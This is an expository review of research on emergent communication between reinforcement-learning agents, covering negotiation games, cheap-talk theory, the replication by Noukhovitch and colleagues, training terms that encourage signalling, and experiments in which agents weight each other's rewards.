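In one recorded game between prosocial agents, the pool held four units of the first item, five of the second and one of the third. Agent A valued the three items at 1, 7 and 9 per unit, and agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. The best division gives A all five units of the second item and B everything else, for a joint reward of 35 + 28 + 10 = 73. A cannot work this out from its own values, because it values the third item highly enough that keeping it looks worthwhile.

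On its first turn, A wrote the symbol 3 six times and made a hidden offer to keep the second and third items, which would have earned the pair 72. B replied with 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. A then repeated its message but gave up the third item in its new offer, which produced the best division.

The change was worth a single point, and A might have changed its offer for some other reason. The reward is better evidence that the agents were listening. Cao and colleagues trained separate pairs without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend, and the pairs that could exchange symbols earned more.

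The two prosocial agents had settled into different roles. B, which moves second, used a wide variety of symbols. A few pairs of symbols were common and many were rare, which resembles word frequencies in human languages. A's messages were repetitive, and it acted as the listener. The rules treat the agents the same except for who goes first. But these roles make sense, because once A has information about both agents' values, it can find the best division alone, and B doesn't need information about A's values.

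### Selfish agents with binding offers

Selfish pairs did negotiate when they could see each other's offers. They reached 0.87 of the maximum, and the two agents got roughly equal shares, each more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Cao and colleagues note that people got about 60% in a similar game, based on negotiation data Lewis and colleagues collected in 2017.

One recorded game shows how the agents compromised. The pool held five units of the first item, five of the second and one of the third. Agent A valued the items at 8, 7 and 1, and agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. The last two columns give what each agent would have earned if the other agent had accepted the proposal.

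| Offer | Made by | Units the proposer would keep | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3, 4, 4 | impossible | impossible |
| Second | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 |
| Third | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Fourth | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 |

A first asked for four units of an item, though only one was available. In its final offer, B gave up one more unit of the second item than in its previous offer. This lowered B's score by 3 points and raised A's by 7, because A values the item more. Together they would earn 72 of a possible 77 points.

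The same pattern appeared across many games. The agent that moved first ended with a reward lower than the value of its opening demand by 0.24 of the available reward, and the other agent ended lower by 0.18. The joint value of the offers rose as the negotiation went on, which suggests that the agents were learning something from each other's offers.

An offer can convey this kind of information credibly because the other agent may accept it. An agent that offers an item it values highly may well lose it, but it risks nothing by sending a string of symbols. Selfish pairs reached 0.87 with visible offers, whether or not they could also send symbols. The success of the offers is therefore weak evidence about cheap talk.

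### Mixed populations

In a third experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one fixed agent against a community of ten partners. Either one or five of the partners were prosocial, and the rest were selfish. In each training episode, the fixed agent played a batch of games with a randomly chosen partner, and both learned from the results. In some runs, the fixed agent received a name tag identifying its partner.

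The researchers tested the fixed agent only against the prosocial partners, to see whether a selfish agent would learn to exploit them and whether a prosocial agent would learn to cooperate with them. The table gives the results when the fixed agent moved first. It shows the selfish agent's own reward and, for the prosocial agent, the joint reward.

| Fixed agent and channel | 1 prosocial partner, no names | 1 prosocial partner, names | 5 prosocial partners, no names | 5 prosocial partners, names |
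|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, offers only | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Selfish, symbols only | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prosocial, offers only | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prosocial, symbols only | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When offers were visible, knowing its partner's name helped the selfish agent a great deal. It could save its greediest offers for the partners that would accept them, instead of treating all partners alike. A selfish partner would presumably refuse a demand for everything. The network stored a list of numbers for each named partner, and these lists clustered by whether the partner was selfish or prosocial, although nobody had given the network that information.

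When the agents could exchange only symbols, the selfish agent took almost everything, whether or not it had names. It didn't need to mislead its partners, because they couldn't see its offers. Cao and colleagues found no sign that the symbols carried information in any of these runs, so although the prosocial partners were exploited, this was not manipulation in the sense of harmful information transfer.

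Cao and colleagues found only one setting in which agents used symbols to transmit information. In that setting, the fixed agent was prosocial and moved first, half of its ten partners were prosocial, and it was not given its partners' names. The pairs earned 0.98 of the maximum, compared with 0.95 for prosocial pairs with no channel. When only one of the ten partners was prosocial, the fixed agent did no better with symbols than prosocial pairs did without a channel.

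Cao and colleagues suspect that names discouraged communication because agents could use them to identify prosocial partners and then ignore the symbols. The rewards offer little support for this. The same setting scored 0.97 with names, and the scores with and without names both had a standard deviation of 0.06. Evidence for a difference therefore has to come from how the agents used their symbols.

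Even in the successful setting, the community had no common language. Cao and colleagues ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often they appeared in each partner's games with the fixed agent, then compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, so the partners used the symbols in largely unrelated ways. They never played each other and so had no reason to agree on a code, which may explain the result.

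The experiment shows that a prosocial agent can fail to develop a useful code when most of its training partners are selfish, even though it is tested only with partners that share its goal. It does not show that half of a population must be prosocial before communication can begin, because the researchers tried only two proportions and every game involved the same fixed agent.

### Does the theory predict silence?

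Cao and colleagues say that the lack of communication between their selfish agents agrees with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as predicting no communication "once agent interests diverge by a finite amount". If this means that any conflict rules out communication, it is wrong, because Crawford and Sobel's uniform model allows partial communication at any bias below 1/4.

The phrase is correct if it means that communication ends once the conflict passes some threshold. But one would then have to show that selfish negotiators are past the threshold, which the experiment doesn't measure. It would be hard to measure, because the negotiation game has no single number that corresponds to the bias in the Crawford–Sobel model. Unlike in that model, both agents have private information, send messages and make decisions.

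Since babbling is always an equilibrium, the selfish agents' uninformative messages are only weak evidence for the theory's prediction about conflicting interests. The contrast between the two reward schemes is more useful. Messages became informative when the agents had identical rewards but not when each agent cared only about its own reward, which fits the general claim that closer interests allow more communication. But with only two reward schemes, the experiment couldn't show whether communication fades gradually or stops abruptly as interests diverge.

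The stronger reading still spread. Lazaridou and Baroni write that the selfish agents' reliance on offers corroborates Crawford and Sobel's analysis. Elsewhere in the survey, they more cautiously say that meaningful communication is "not guaranteed" when incentives differ. They also describe a 2019 study in which Jaques and colleagues found that ordinary cheap talk failed among selfish agents in a different set of games, where individual and collective interests clash over many steps.

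Later work supports the finding that selfish agents often fail to communicate, but also shows that agents can communicate despite some conflict. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) found that agents with partly conflicting interests could learn to communicate using standard algorithms, and communicated more when their interests were closer. Language models, which start out with a shared language, can benefit from talking even in competitive games. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), letting them talk before dividing resources raised their joint efficiency under competition from 18.0% to 63.2%.

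## Why the selfish negotiators fell silent

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao and colleagues presented selfish agents' failure to use symbols as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suggested that the game might be too competitive, or that selfish agents might need to play each other repeatedly. But agents can fail to communicate for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

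| Possible cause | Why the channel stays empty | What should fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much conflict | The game has no equilibrium with informative messages | Rewards that agree more |
| One agent gains from silence | The agent that earns most without messages has no reason to send any | Rules that make silence costly for both |
| Failure of learning | An informative equilibrium exists, but training doesn't reach it | Better training with the same rewards |

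In the Crawford–Sobel model, neither player prefers silence before the sender learns the state. In bargaining, one agent may prefer silence because it already gets nearly everything without talking, even if both agents have something to trade.

### A replication with a different winner

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the selfish half of the experiment in 2021. The original code was not public, so they worked with the original researchers and spent several weeks trying to match the results with the same training settings. Pairs that could see each other's offers behaved much as before, dividing the pool almost evenly, with agent A, which moves first, slightly ahead.

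With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, though it was agent A in the replication and agent B in the 2018 study. Noukhovitch and colleagues find A's dominance more plausible because it matches the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Varying the number of turns at random did not remove A's advantage.

But the rules allow either agent to dominate. Suppose A always demands the whole pool and never accepts an offer, while B always accepts. B gets nothing, but it would also get nothing by refusing, and A cannot do better than the whole pool. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse is also an equilibrium, with B refusing A's opening offer and demanding everything, and A accepting. Small differences between the two setups could therefore have decided which agent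 won.

The more important disagreement is about the effect of the symbols. In the replication, A took nearly everything with or without them. Noukhovitch and colleagues read the 2018 result as a fairly even but unstable split. The two results may be closer than that suggests, because Cao and colleagues described agents that randomly alternated in taking all the items, which is an even split only on average. Still, when the agents had symbols, one of them consistently dominated in 2021 but not in 2018. Noukhovitch and colleagues trust their own result more because an agent that already takes everything has no reason to let a new channel change that.

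### A test with offers that agents can hide

The agents might simply have found the symbols too hard to learn. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the string of symbols with three switches, one for each kind of item. If a switch was on, the other agent saw the true number of units in the proposal. If it was off, the other agent saw a zero. An agent could reveal its whole offer by turning on all three switches, and the pair didn't have to invent a code, because the numbers in an offer already determine the rewards. (The paper's formula applies the switches to the agent's private values, but its text refers to proposals.)

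The rewards were the same as with symbols. Agent A learned to hide everything, whereas agent B tended to reveal its proposals.

A's training favoured hiding its demands because B can refuse large demands and accept smaller ones only if it sees them. A then earns more by asking for less. When the demands are hidden, B's decision can't depend on their size, so A loses nothing by demanding the whole pool. Revealing its offers would therefore leave A with about half the pool instead of nearly all of it. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that A "explicitly chooses" not to communicate, but this means only that hiding earned more reward and so became more likely.

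An agent can use the switches to hide its numbers but not to make up new ones, so the switches are not cheap talk. A sender that can prove its claims often has to reveal them, because silence makes the receiver suspicious. But suspicion doesn't help B, because refusing a greedy offer benefits B only if A later accepts one of B's offers, and a dominant A never does.

The test gives stronger evidence about A than about B. If B accepts almost immediately, its switches rarely affect its reward, so its openness could be a by-product of training rather than an attempt to communicate. The test also concerns offers, whereas the symbols of prosocial pairs in 2018 revealed how much agent B valued each item. A might treat a channel for values differently. Even so, A stayed silent when revealing its offer was very easy to learn, which is evidence that its silence was not purely a failure to learn.

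### Ending the game by repeating an offer

If A was silent because it did so well without messages, removing its advantage should allow communication to develop. In the original game, B too easily learned to accept whatever A proposed, so Noukhovitch and colleagues made the game ignore acceptances and end only when an agent repeated the other's last proposal. The items and their values stayed the same.

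This makes it hard to accept an offer blindly. An offer names between 0 and 5 units of each of three kinds of item, so there are 6³ = 216 possible offers, and a random guess has a 1 in 216 chance of being right. A pair could still agree without messages, because both agents see the pool and could learn to name the whole pool every time. In practice, both agents did equally badly without a channel, so both could gain from having one.

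With symbols, each agent now earned clearly more than it did without a channel. Because both benefited, the exchange counts as communication by Noukhovitch and colleagues' standard. When the agents could see each other's offers, the results resembled those of the original game, except that B was now slightly ahead.

The experiment refutes the general claim that selfish agents cannot learn to use cheap talk without special training methods. Under the original rules, the replication's selfish agents also failed to use symbols, so the experiment does not overturn the finding for those rules. It also counts against the idea that the agents' values conflicted too much for them to communicate, since the new rule left those values unchanged.

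But the new rule adds a shared interest. Neither agent gets anything until both name the same division, and using symbols to announce their next proposals would help them do that. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared only rewards in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the agents told each other what they valued.

Training also remained somewhat chaotic, and the total reward was low. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the low reward to how competitive the game is, since agents that value the items similarly have little to gain by trading. But selfish pairs in the 2018 experiment, whose interests conflicted just as much, earned 0.87 of the maximum when they could see each other's offers. The training settings may partly explain the low reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the original settings, and in asappresearch's informal reproduction the scores of selfish pairs had depended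 heavily on the entropy weights.

### Silence between agents with the same reward

Agents can fail to communicate even when their interests don't conflict. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) studied pairs of agents that always received the same reward, and many of these pairs still failed to use their channel.

The problem is the circular one behind every babbling equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by being the first to use the messages. One might expect a small amount of information to be enough to start the process, but often it isn't. Suppose a receiver has to guess whether the state is A, which has a probability of 0.6, or B, which has a probability of 0.4. The sender uses the right message with probability q, and q starts at 0.5, which is pure chance. After hearing "B", the receiver should guess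 B only if

0.4q > 0.6(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 0.6. Until then, the receiver does best by always guessing A. Meanwhile the sender earns 0.6 on average whatever it says, so it gets no reward for becoming more accurate. Only luck can take q from 0.5 to above 0.6. The entropy bonus that encourages exploration makes this harder because it pushes the sender's choices back towards randomness.

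Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training objective to break the circle. The first encourages the sender to use different messages in different situations by minimising

−λH(m̄) + (H(m|x) − H_target)²

Here H(m̄) is the entropy of the sender's messages averaged over all situations, and H(m|x) is the entropy of its message given what it has observed. The weight λ is unrelated to how much an agent cares about the other's reward. Lowering H(m|x) to zero would maximise the mutual information, but aiming for zero gave poor results. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the training signal becomes unmanageable as the sender's choices approach certainty. They therefore set a target for H(m|x), typically half the maximum entropy.

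The second term encourages the receiver to react to messages. The receiver also learns to estimate how likely it would be to take each action if every message were blank, and training encourages its actual probabilities to differ from those estimates. Neither term specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of reacting to messages would lower the reward. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, so that ordinary learning from reward can improve how they use it.

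In the first experiment, the sender saw an image of a handwritten digit and picked one of 20 symbols. The receiver saw the symbol and a different digit, then had to name the sum of the two digits. Both earned a reward of 1 if the answer was right and 0 otherwise. Without communication they could expect a reward of about 0.1, and Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its reward ended above 0.2.

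In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but could not reach it. The other could reach the treasure but had to search for it. The first agent could send one of five symbols at every step. A run counted as good if its final reward was above 13, the highest reached in 50 runs without communication. Each figure below comes from 50 runs.

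| Training | Digit sums: good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| With listening term | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| With signalling term | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| With both terms | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit task also gave direct evidence of the circular problem. At intervals during training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. When the agents trained on reward alone, both potential gains stayed low. When the receiver got the listening term, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed. When the sender got the signalling term, the receiver's rose first and the sender's followed. Adding a term for one agent therefore gave its partner something to learn from.

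In Treasure Hunt, the agents often settled for a limited code. In a typical successful run with both terms, the finder reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was there about 75% of the time. To check that the collector was listening, Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel and sent that symbol continuously. The collector then reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the override.

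These results mean that silence between selfish agents is not by itself evidence of conflict. They don't show that a learning failure silenced the negotiators, and prosocial agents did learn to use symbols with the same algorithm. A direct test would be to train selfish agents in the original negotiation game with the two added training terms. If A still hid its offers, the incentive would be the better explanation. Eccles and colleagues tested the terms only in fully cooperative games, and they warn that in games with some conflict, an agent that signals or listens more readily may be easier to exploit.

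### Cheap talk in social dilemmas

There is also some evidence against Cao and colleagues' suggestion that selfish agents need repeated play. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents that interacted over many steps. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking ruins the supply. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. An agent does better in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all of them would earn more if more of them cooperated.

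Each agent could send one symbol to all the others at every step. When the agents learned what to send from the game's reward alone, their symbols had almost no relation to what other agents did next, so repeated interaction was not enough to produce communication. The cause is unclear, because the agents had reasons to mislead each other and also faced the circular problem that Eccles and colleagues describe.

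Jaques and colleagues then rewarded agents for sending messages that changed what the others did. The extra reward for a message m was

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

where p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of agent j's possible actions after it receives m in situation sⱼ. The second set of probabilities is an average over the messages that the sender could have sent instead. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets are, and is zero if the message made no difference. Only the choice of messages depended on this reward, and the agents still learned their other actions from the game's reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the game's reward no weight at all in training the messages.

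Agents trained this way learned faster and, for most of training, earned more as a group than agents with plain cheap talk. Their symbols also matched their own actions more consistently. Lowe and colleagues showed that this measure can be misleading when a network chooses messages and actions from the same internal layers, as these networks did. But the agents with plain cheap talk had the same design, so the shared layers don't explain the difference between the two groups.

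The final group rewards show how much of the gain depended on the messages. The list of final scores omits the agents with plain cheap talk, so the first row is for ordinary agents without a channel.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for actions, no channel | 190 | 1073 |

In both games, rewarding agents for influencing others through ordinary actions worked better than rewarding them for doing so through messages. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained to influence others moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. The agents did not need a separate channel to convey this kind of information, just as the negotiators could learn from each other's offers.

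Even with the influence reward, messages had an above-average effect in fewer than 10% of steps, and Jaques and colleagues found strong coordination only at those moments. Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 training conditions. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful to the agents that received them, but it is not conclusive, since agents that learned well for other reasons might both respond to messages and collect more apples.

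Jaques and colleagues also argue that influence through messages cannot be harmful, because a receiver can ignore them and will act on them only if that increases its own reward. This holds on average for a receiver that responds in the best way, but a learning receiver may take time to adjust. They also note that lying might pay off in one-off meetings, where the sender has no future influence to lose. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that a measure of influence can't distinguish communication from manipulation, since both change behaviour.

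The influence reward also failed to help in the cooperative games of Eccles and colleagues. None of the 50 runs of the digit game with this reward produced a useful code, and in Treasure Hunt it brought no significant improvement. They point out that a sender can maximise its influence over a fixed receiver while ignoring its own observations. The reward therefore gives the sender no reason to use different messages for different digits.

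Conflict and learning problems can also reinforce each other. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a sender's messages are mostly random early in training. A receiver with different interests may quickly learn to ignore them, and then the sender has nothing to gain by improving them. The paper's method accounts for the receiver's likely response when updating the sender, and it adds constraints meant to ensure that the receiver benefits from following the messages. They report that it works in several games with partly conflicting interests. But the sender needs access to the receiver's policy, which agents that learn separately would not normally have.

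### Separating incentives from learning

Garrido-Merchán argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that two agents with an unused channel may have learned correctly and settled on a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If so, a larger channel or a better optimiser will not help, and the agents need something that favours the informative equilibrium, such as a small penalty for sending messages. Garrido-Merchán also claims that the amount of information agents exchange under conflicting rewards measures how far those rewards disagree. This would be true only if training reliably reached the most informative equilibrium. Otherwise, agents whose rewards differ only slightly might also babble.

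*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that learning can reduce communication even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. In its simulations, simple learning algorithms play a cheap-talk game. If the receiver is too cautious to fully follow the sender's advice, the sender gains by exaggerating to correct for this, and messages bunch at the extremes of the scale. With enough exploration, full honesty is unstable, and the long-run messages are highly but not fully informative.

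*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for cooperation without messages. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, even though the payoffs stayed fixed. Training was stable throughout, and the collapse persisted when the experimenters changed the learning rate, the optimiser and other settings. The agents shared one neural network, so the finding may not apply to separate learners like the negotiators. But it shows that stable training doesn't prove that the agents' incentives produced the outcome.

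Language models already share a language, so testing them doesn't depend on the agents inventing a code. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* included pairs whose goals were fully compatible. These pairs reached the best joint outcome in 39.7% of rounds without talk and 70.2% with talk. Conflicting goals cannot explain why they still missed it in 29.8% of the rounds with talk.

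## Between selfish and prosocial: weighting the other side's reward

The selfish and prosocial agents in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* represent the two ends of a scale. An agent i with a partner j can also learn from a mixed reward,

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + λRⱼ

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are what the game pays each agent, and λ is the reward weight. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish and one with λ = 1 is prosocial. At λ = 0.5, a point for the partner counts as much as half a point for the agent itself.

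The idea used in the negotiation experiment comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They wrote the mixed reward as (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ, so an agent is fully prosocial at α = 0.5 and ignores its own reward at α = 1. Dividing by 1 − α gives the formula above, with λ = α/(1 − α). This doesn't change which strategy earns most, but it does change the size of the rewards relative to any exploration bonus.

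### What the weight does in the Crawford–Sobel game

Write x for a − θ, the amount by which the receiver's action exceeds the state. A selfish sender with bias b then loses (x − b)² and a selfish receiver loses x². A sender with weight λ loses

(x − b)² + λx² = (1 + λ)·(x − b/(1 + λ))² + λb²/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side comes from completing the square. The last term does not depend on the action, and the factor 1 + λ only rescales the loss, so the sender behaves exactly like a selfish sender with the smaller bias b/(1 + λ).

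If the receiver mixes rewards too, it loses x² + λ(x − b)². This is smallest at x = λb/(1 + λ), so the receiver now wants an action somewhat above the state. The gap between the two agents' preferred actions is

b/(1 + λ) − λb/(1 + λ) = b(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

*The Algorithmic Advantage* notes that only the difference between the two sides' biases matters. Measuring actions from the receiver's new preferred point gives the original game, with this difference in place of b.

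The table uses b = 0.3, which is above the limit of 1/4, so selfish agents can only babble. It gives the most informative equilibrium at each weight. "Error removed" is the reduction in the receiver's expected squared error about the state, compared with babbling.

| λ | Both mix: gap | Both mix: intervals | Both mix: error removed | Only sender mixes: gap | Only sender mixes: intervals | Only sender mixes: error removed |
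|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0% | 0.30 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 2 | 36% | 0.24 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | 63% | 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 3 | 83% | 0.17 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 100% | 0.15 | 2 | 48% |

When both agents use λ = 0.5, the gap is 0.1, and the sender can reveal whether the state lies below or above 0.3. A second interval becomes possible once λ exceeds 1/11, and a third at about 0.57. As λ rises, the number of intervals increases in steps, while the error falls smoothly.

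A prosocial sender facing a selfish receiver still cannot be fully honest. It prefers the action halfway between the two agents' selfish ideals, which is 0.15 higher than the receiver's ideal. Making only one agent prosocial therefore closes less than half of the gap to full information in this example.

The weight also changes what the agents earn when no messages pass between them. At λ = 0.5 without a channel, the receiver picks 0.6 instead of 0.5 because it gives weight to the sender's reward, which cuts the sender's loss from 0.173 to 0.123. Two-interval messages cut it further, to 0.071. About half of the sender's gain therefore comes from the receiver's weighting rather than from messages. Researchers comparing rewards across weights would credit the whole gain to communication unless they also trained agents without a channel at every weight.

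### A game where the weight makes no difference until it reaches 1

In the earlier two-state game, the receiver earns 2 for matching the state and the sender earns 2 whenever the receiver picks the high action. If only the sender mixes rewards, then in the low state an honest message that the receiver believes leads to the low action and gives the sender 2λ, while a successful lie gives it 2. The sender therefore prefers to lie whenever λ is below 1, and babbling is the only equilibrium. At λ = 1, the sender is indifferent between the receiver's two actions in the low state, and honest signalling becomes an equilibrium.

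Honesty becomes possible at λ = g/l, where g is the sender's gain from lying and l is the receiver's loss, so the jump need not come at exactly 1. Doubling the receiver's stakes would move the threshold from 1 to 0.5. The change is sudden because there are only two actions, and the sender's preference between them either flips or stays the same. In the Crawford–Sobel game, a sender that cares slightly more about the receiver wants a slightly lower action, and the set of credible messages shifts a little.

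If the receiver also gives weight to the sender's reward, messages become pointless. With any λ above 0, the receiver picks the high action even without a message, because the two states are equally likely and the sender prefers the high action. At λ = 1, this earns the highest possible joint reward. An experimenter who tested only selfish pairs and prosocial pairs could find the channel useless in both cases.

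*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that cheap talk is uninformative in a model where every type of sender, well-meaning or not, wants the receiver to cooperate more. Adding a message cost that differs between the types makes messages partly informative, even if the cost is arbitrarily small.

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) trained agents on a game much like the two-state game. A student is strong with probability 1/3. A professor knows whether the student is strong and chooses whether to recommend the student. A recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for hiring nobody. The professor earns 1 whenever the recruiter hires.

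The professor in this game commits in advance to a rule that the recruiter can see. This makes it a game of persuasion, which gives the sender more power than cheap talk does. With cheap talk, the professor would recommend everyone and the recruiter would hire nobody. With commitment, the professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, which is just enough for the recruiter to hire, and the professor earns 2/3 on average instead of the 1/3 it would earn by being honest.

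Sreenivas and Larson also let the professor claim a share c of the recruiter's reward, which enters the professor's reward just as λ would. The best rule changes only when c passes

ĉ = (sender's loss from honest advice) / (receiver's gain from honest advice)

Compared with recommending everyone, honesty lowers the professor's reward by 2/3 and raises the recruiter's by 2/3, so ĉ = 1. The professor's rule does not change if the weight on the recruiter's reward is below 1.

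The trained agents roughly followed this. Over 100 trials, the professor usually settled on recommending all strong students and 45% of weak ones, or on the same code with the two messages swapped. The professor earned 0.54 on average and the recruiter 0.06. When the professor could also ask for a share, in steps of 0.2, its rule hardly changed, and the rewards were 0.55 and 0.02. But the professor chose the share itself, so this was not a controlled comparison of weights.

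### Agents trained with graded interests

Few experiments train communicating agents at several degrees of shared interest. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) groups studies of invented codes as cooperative, semi-cooperative or competitive, rather than by degree of shared interest. It lists only one study of a fully competitive setting.

A second experiment by Sreenivas and Larson comes closest. A receiver moves around a 10 × 10 grid that holds one apple and one diamond. When the receiver collects either one, it reappears elsewhere. The receiver earns 1 per apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves, but cannot move. It earns cos θ per apple and sin θ per diamond, where the angle θ sets how far its interests differ from the receiver's.

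The angle θ is equivalent to a weight on the receiver's reward. Dividing the sender's reward by sin θ gives one point per diamond plus cot θ points per apple, so the sender wants diamonds for itself and gives the receiver's apples a weight of λ = cot θ. Only the sender's reward includes the other agent's reward.

At the start of each episode, the sender commits to a probability p of recommending the move that is best for the receiver rather than the move that is best for itself. It learns which of six values of p gives it the most reward, and the receiver learns when to follow the advice. Sreenivas and Larson tested six angles, with 10 random seeds each, and two fields of view for the receiver, which saw either about 10% or about half of the grid.

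| Angle | Equivalent λ | Narrow view: apples | Narrow view: diamonds | Narrow view: receiver's reward | Wide view: receiver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | apples only | 74.8 | 3.9 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 65.6 | 27.7 | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| 45° | 1 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 0.58 | 31.3 | 62.4 | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | 0 | 14.6 | 68.5 | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| 180° | opposed | 14.6 | 68.3 | −6.2 | 31.8 |
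| No sender | – | – | – | −20.8 | 11.7 |

The receiver's reward is always about 21 below its apple count, so there seems to be a fixed cost of playing.

The receiver's reward fell gradually as interests diverged, even though with the narrow view the sender typically settled on p = 0 and always gave the advice that suited itself. The decline was gradual because a sender that values apples at 0.58 of a diamond still picks routes that collect more apples than a sender that doesn't value them at all. The receiver followed even self-serving advice because it did worse alone.

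With the wide view, the sender had to give more helpful advice, because a receiver that can see half the grid can manage without it. The sender used higher values of p, but these fell as the angle grew, so here the advice itself gradually became less helpful.

The paper's theory doesn't fully explain the wide-view results. It predicts that the sender gives just enough good advice to make following worthwhile. If we take the narrow-view reward of 11.0 as what a fully obedient receiver earns from self-serving advice, then at 60° p should be close to 0 and the receiver should earn about 12. The receiver earned 43.3, probably because the formula assumes it follows either all of the advice or none of it, whereas the trained receiver decided at every step and could ignore the sender when an apple was in view.

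At 180°, the sender loses a point for every apple, yet its advice oddly raised the receiver's reward above what the receiver earned alone. The sender could not stay silent because it could choose only between two kinds of advice, whereas in a cheap-talk game it could have sent meaningless messages. A rough calculation from the apple counts suggests that, with the narrow view, the sender would have earned about −21 if the receiver had acted alone, compared with −35.4 in the experiment.

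Sreenivas and Larson repeated the experiment, using 20 trials, with a receiver that searches more systematically when it acts alone. The pattern was similar, and with the narrow view the largest drop again came between 45° and 60°, from 36.9 to 11.9. In that interval, λ falls below 1 and the sender begins to value diamonds more than apples.

Letting the sender take a share of the receiver's reward made the sender give more weight to apples, but left the receiver worse off. At 45° with the narrow view, the average number of apples rose from 53.3 to 58.8, while the receiver's reward fell from 33.2 to 5.5. When their interests were reasonably close, the sender asked for at least 80% of what the receiver earned. A reward weight gives the sender a reason to care about the receiver's reward without taking any of it, so the two methods can have similar effects on advice and opposite effects on the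 receiver's reward.

The experiment provides little evidence about how partial conflict affects the codes agents invent. The messages were recommended moves, so the agents didn't have to agree on what the messages meant, and the sender could work out the best route for either agent from the start. The sender also kept to its announced p throughout each episode, which a cheap-talk sender cannot commit to doing.

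### Graded rewards without messages, and messages without graded rewards

Other researchers have varied how much players' interests align in games without a message channel. A review, *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes a two-player Atari game in which the player that lost a point always received −1 and the scorer received anything from −1 to +1. When the scorer received +1, one player's gain was the other's loss. When it received −1, both players did best by keeping the ball in play. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) uses a game in which players pay into a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor they are unsure of and then split equally. The study looks at reputation, social norms and added rewards as ways to encourage cooperation.

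In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), each agent has a target angle for how it wants reward split between itself and the rest of the group. An agent with a target of 45° prefers an even split, whereas a prosocial agent (λ = 1) would accept a very uneven split if it raised the total.

Studies that do include messages mostly compare fully selfish agents with fully cooperative ones. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a cooperative team and then replaced one member with a selfish agent, which they expected to send false reports when rewards were limited. This changes the number of selfish agents without varying how selfish each one is.

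*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared individual and shared rewards for teams of four copies of a small language model. In one task, each agent held a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted the full sorted list. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward, but only 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. With individual rewards, many agents learned to read the others' numbers without ever sending their own. In a second task, the agents searched a tree of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Success did not differ significantly between the two rewards, because teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward. Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once, so these results may not be stable.

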